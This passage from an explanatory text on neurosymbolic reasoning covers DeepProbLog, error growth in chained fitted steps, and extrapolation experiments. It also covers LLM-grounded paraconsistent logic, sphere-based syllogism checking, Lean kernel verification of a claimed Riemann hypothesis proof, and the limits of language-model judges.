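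DeepProbLog combines a trained neural network with exact probabilistic inference over logical rules. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) illustrate it with the addition of handwritten digits. The network gives probabilities for which digit each image shows, and a logical rule adds the digits. Suppose the network gives one image a 90% chance of being 3 and a 10% chance of being 8, and gives the other a 100% chance of being 5. DeepProbLog then correctly calculates a 90% chance that the sum is 8 and a 10% chance that it is 13. The same rule extends to longer numbers without more training. But if the first image is a smudge and the network gives a high probability to the wrong digit, DeepProbLog will give the same high probability to the wrong sum.

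### Error growth over a chain of steps

As with the ancestor rule, errors can grow when a system chains many fitted steps. If each step adds an error of at most ε and magnifies earlier errors by a factor of at most L, then:

```
error after step k  ≤  ε + L × (error after step k − 1)

error after n steps ≤  ε × (1 + L + L² + ... + Lⁿ⁻¹)
```

The sum comes from applying the inequality n times, starting from an error of 0. If ε is 0.0001 and every step can double an error, the bound after 20 steps is 0.0001 × (2²⁰ − 1), or about 105. A bound this large guarantees nothing when the right answers lie between 0 and 1. This is again a worst case, and if the steps don't magnify errors, the bound is only 0.002.

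Exact steps add no error of their own, so a chain of only exact steps stays exact at any length. But an exact step can magnify an error from an earlier fitted step. If only the first of the 20 steps is fitted and each later step doubles its input, the bound is still 0.0001 × 2¹⁹, or about 52, compared with 0.0001 if only the last step is fitted. The fitted step often has to come first, because a system must read an image or a sentence before it can reason about it. Converting the result to definite symbols at that point stops small errors from growing, as clean-up does for vector sums, but it turns a large error into a definite false fact.

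### Distant queries that the data settle

Rocha and colleagues also argue that a model must have committed to an exact rule to identify which distant questions it can answer. They tested this with a function of two coordinates, sin(x² + y²), which forms ripples around the origin that get narrower farther out. They trained on 1,200 points in a quarter ring, at distances of 1 to 2.2 from the origin, and tested on queries at distances of 2.2 to 4.

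One method searched through formulas built from a fixed set of operations and found the right one. In this formula, the function repeats whenever x² + y² increases by 2π, or about 6.28. The training data cover values of x² + y² from 1 to 4.84, and the queries cover values from 4.84 to 16. Because the function repeats, the training data also determine its value from 7.28 to 11.12 and from 13.57 to 16, which is 6.27 of the 11.16 units in the query range, or 56.2%. Of the actual queries, 56.3% fell in these intervals. The formula's error on the queries was about 10⁻¹⁶, which is the rounding error of the computer's arithmetic.

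The researchers compared this with six neural networks trained on the same data, using disagreement among the networks as a warning sign. They also tried a simpler warning sign, the distance from a query to the nearest training point:

| Queries | Share (%) | Average distance to nearest training point | Average disagreement of the networks | Error of the networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled by the data | 56.3 | 1.16 | 0.78 | 4.43 |
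| Not settled | 43.7 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 4.21 |

The function stays between −1 and 1, so answering 0 every time would never be off by more than 1. The networks did far worse, and their disagreement was less than a quarter of their error. Both warning signs, distance from the data and disagreement among the networks, also tended to be higher for queries whose answers the data settled than for those it left open. In a random pair with one query of each kind, the settled one is farther from the data 69% of the time and causes more disagreement 67% of the time. A system that abstained on distant queries would therefore decline many that the data settled.

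Rocha and colleagues class some queries as "not settled" because repetition alone doesn't link them to any training point. The formula is right, however, so someone who trusts all of it can answer every query correctly, including those beyond the 56.3% that can be answered from repetition alone. This fits their broader point that which answers the data determine depends on which rules one is willing to assume.

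### Who chose the hypotheses

The formula search's operations included the sine, which may have helped it. Rocha and colleagues repeated the search without the sine, and it returned a wrong formula with no warning. That formula's score beat the other candidates by more than twice the lead that the method requires. The only sign of trouble was its error on the training data, which was about four orders of magnitude above the noise floor. With noisier data, a wrong formula could fit to within the noise, and the error would not reveal the problem.

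Having the sine available was not enough, however. Networks built from sine functions fitted the training data much better than ordinary ReLU networks, with errors 6 to 116 times lower, but at unseen distances they were still off by 1.10 to 1.31. Such a network blends many sine waves without selecting a single formula.

Rocha and colleagues add that neural networks also depend on their designers' assumptions, which are spread across the architecture and training method rather than listed where others can inspect them. But they concede that nearly all the exactness in current systems comes from structure that people supplied. The experiment therefore shows, for one simple function, what a system gains once it has the right class of rules. It doesn't show how a system could find that class by itself. Rocha and colleagues also say that the criterion is not a theorem and describe results that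 would refute it.

For some tasks, nobody can write down a suitable class. Rocha and colleagues cite a comparison by Li and colleagues on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. Two models with the same architecture were trained on the same problems. One wrote a program and ran it, while the other predicted the answer directly. The programs did better on precise calculations and combinations of several concepts, and direct prediction did better on vaguer perceptual concepts. Combining the two methods came close to human performance.

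### A language model inside a logic

Some systems use a fitted model during inference but prove a guarantee for everything else. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025) use a language model to assess basic statements, such as "Valium is a sedative", and leave the reasoning to a logic program. The program queries the model separately on whether it can verify each statement and whether it can refute it, repeating each query several times and taking the majority answer.

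The answers can conflict. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement, so "Valium is addictive" and "Valium is not addictive" together imply even that Socrates is a pig. Allen and colleagues therefore use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction affects only the conclusions that depend on it.

They tested the judging step on 400 question-and-answer pairs from SimpleQA, half of them correct. The three larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave these results on average:

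| Can verify | Can refute | How the program treats the statement | Share of pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True | 23 |
| No | Yes | False | 36 |
| Yes | Yes | Contradictory | 31 |
| No | No | Unknown | 11 |

The models gave a definite verdict on about 58% of the pairs. The F1 score for those verdicts, averaged over the true and false classes, was 0.74, compared with 0.66 when the models had to call every pair true or false.

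Allen and colleagues prove that their reasoning procedure remains sound and complete when a language model supplies the truth values. The proof requires only that the program store the verdict on each statement and never change it, so the theorem would hold even if a coin toss decided each verdict. The theorem guarantees that the reasoning adds no errors, but the researchers acknowledge that a wrong verdict still leads to wrong conclusions.

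The arrangement can also expose faulty rules. Allen and colleagues entered 200 facts and 28 rules about medicines, some of them deliberately false, such as a rule that benzodiazepines are not addictive. The program derived 712 new statements, including that Valium is not addictive, and GPT-4o's verdicts produced 92 contradictions. GPT-4o also classified the claim that aspirin is safe for the heart as neither verifiable nor refutable, which is reasonable because the answer depends on the patient. Applying the rules took 0.006 seconds, and obtaining the model's verdicts on the new statements took 463 seconds. The demonstration used well-documented facts, and it would not have detected an error shared by the rules and the model.

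### Syllogisms as arrangements of spheres

In *Neural Reasoning for Sure Through Constructing Explainable Models*, Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2025) remove the fitted judgement altogether, but for a much smaller set of problems. Their system handles syllogisms, arguments such as "All Greeks are human, all humans are mortal, so all Greeks are mortal". It represents each group by a sphere instead of a single vector. "All X are Y" means that sphere X lies inside sphere Y, and "no X are Y" means that the spheres don't overlap.

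Unlike similarity, containment works in only one direction. The sphere for people with a brother can lie inside the sphere for people with a sibling, which avoids the soft prover's mistake of concluding that anyone with a sibling has a brother.

To test a syllogism, the system looks for a counterexample by moving and resizing three spheres. In a counterexample to the argument about Greeks, the sphere for Greeks would be inside the sphere for humans, and the sphere for humans inside the sphere for mortals, but the sphere for Greeks would not be entirely inside the sphere for mortals. No such arrangement exists, so the argument is valid. An ordinary search couldn't establish this, because it might have failed only by getting stuck. Dong and colleagues prove that their procedure finds an arrangement in one round whenever one exists, so if it fails, there is none.

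There are 256 types of syllogism, of which 24 are valid. The system classified all 256 correctly in each of nine tests, with spheres of 2 to 3,000 dimensions. It took an average of 17.7 seconds to confirm a valid type and 3.5 seconds to refute an invalid one. An ordinary program could classify syllogisms by looking up the 24 valid types in a list, so the result matters mainly because it shows that embeddings can support exact reasoning if they represent the right relation.

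Dong and colleagues also used the system to check ChatGPT's syllogisms. It checked the decisions and explanations without errors and sent its findings back to ChatGPT in a prompt. Accuracy rose from 46.9% to 59.0% for GPT-3.5-turbo and from 82.4% to 84.8% for GPT-4o. The gains were limited partly because the models sometimes ignored the feedback. The checker can guarantee the answers users receive only if it can block those that fail its checks.

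### A model searches and a kernel checks

Formal proof is the strongest case of this division of labour, because the exact part covers a very wide range of mathematics. Lean, a widely used proof assistant, is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. For example, the kernel lets a proof conclude B from "A implies B" and "A" only if the two A's are the same after it expands any definitions. This is the same exact matching that makes Datalog sound, applied to a far more expressive language.

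Lean's kernel applies the same rules whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. A model can therefore make thousands of failed attempts without weakening the proof that passes. According to Lean's website, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős in this way, in results announced in May 2026.

A much larger example followed on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes how Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude and published it only as Lean code. The code runs to about 17 million lines. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written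 versions exceeded 250,000 pages.

No person could check so much text in a reasonable time, but computers did so in about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof on 21 November. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis in ordinary prose. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours, but without a formal version they had no exact procedure to settle whether the argument worked.

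### The statement, the axioms and the checker

Lean's kernel guarantees correctness only for the formal statement, given Lean's axioms and a kernel without faults. Each of these conditions leaves some risk, although Lean's website says that the kernel "guarantees absolute correctness".

A proof can be valid but prove something other than what people think. Suppose a programmer asks for a proof that a sorting program always returns a list in the right order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. For the Riemann hypothesis, the formal statement is short enough for experts to examine closely:

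```
For every complex number s:
    if  zeta(s) = 0,
    and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, ...,
    and s is not 1,
    then the real part of s is 1/2.
```

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described this formal statement more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adapted it to suit the proof. Experts in Lean and number theory had also vetted it. To rule out that a different statement had been substituted somewhere in the 17 million lines, volunteers wrote a separate file that contained the original statement and imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to the statement in that file. Rute (2025) had recommended such files in a discussion among Lean users because they give everyone a clear target.

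Most claims have no vetted formal version. If a language model translates them, the model is a fitted component on the path, and the kernel can't detect its translation errors. The exact solver in Feng and Hunter's system had the same limitation.

An axiom is a statement that a proof may assume without proving. Lean lets users add their own axioms, and a user who adds a false one can prove false theorems. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof depends only on the three standard axioms. These state that two propositions are equal if each implies the other, that one can choose an element from any non-empty collection, and that equivalent objects become equal when grouped into classes. Much of Mathlib relies on the same three.

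The kernel itself could have a fault that lets a false step through, though it helps that such programs are fairly small. *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* (2025) counts just over 1,000 lines in the core of one independent checker for Lean, and more than 5,000 with the modules it imports. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the Riemann proof. One of them, nanoda, took about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. The checkers read an exported copy of the proof that could not run code, so instructions hidden in the source files could not tamper with the checkers.

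Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, each come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming set theory is sound. This also addresses the worry that Lean's logic might be flawed.

Older versions of con-leche and con-ron could not check the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. An updated con-leche accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in just over three minutes. Another checker, lean4lean, reached its step limit on five of the 175,187 modules and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. In both cases the checkers were incomplete rather than unsound, since they failed to reach a verdict on a correct proof, which is safer than accepting an incorrect one.

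### Questions that have no checker

For most questions people ask language models, nobody has an exact procedure for deciding whether the answer is right. A program can sometimes check part of an answer, such as whether a recommended software package exists or whether a quotation appears in the cited document. Looking up package names would have caught the invented ones in Dasu and colleagues' tests. A program can't check in the same way whether the package is a good choice or whether the quotation supports the argument.

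Developers often ask a second language model to judge what remains. This judge is also a trained model that compares the answer with patterns from its training, so its approval is another approximate match, not a proof. Allen and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 as judges. Newer models are probably better, but their verdicts still aren't guaranteed to be correct.

Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Rocha and colleagues trained a group of networks on an inverse-square curve and tested them at distances beyond the training range. The networks' disagreement was only 9% of their error, because they all extended the curve as a straight line in much the same direction. Language models that have learned the same misconception can similarly agree on a wrong answer.

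Suppose half of a system's answers are right, and a judge accepts 70% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 70% of the answers it accepts are right. If a second judge is equally accurate and its mistakes are independent of the first judge's, 84% of the answers that both accept are right. If the second judge makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the figure stays at 70%.
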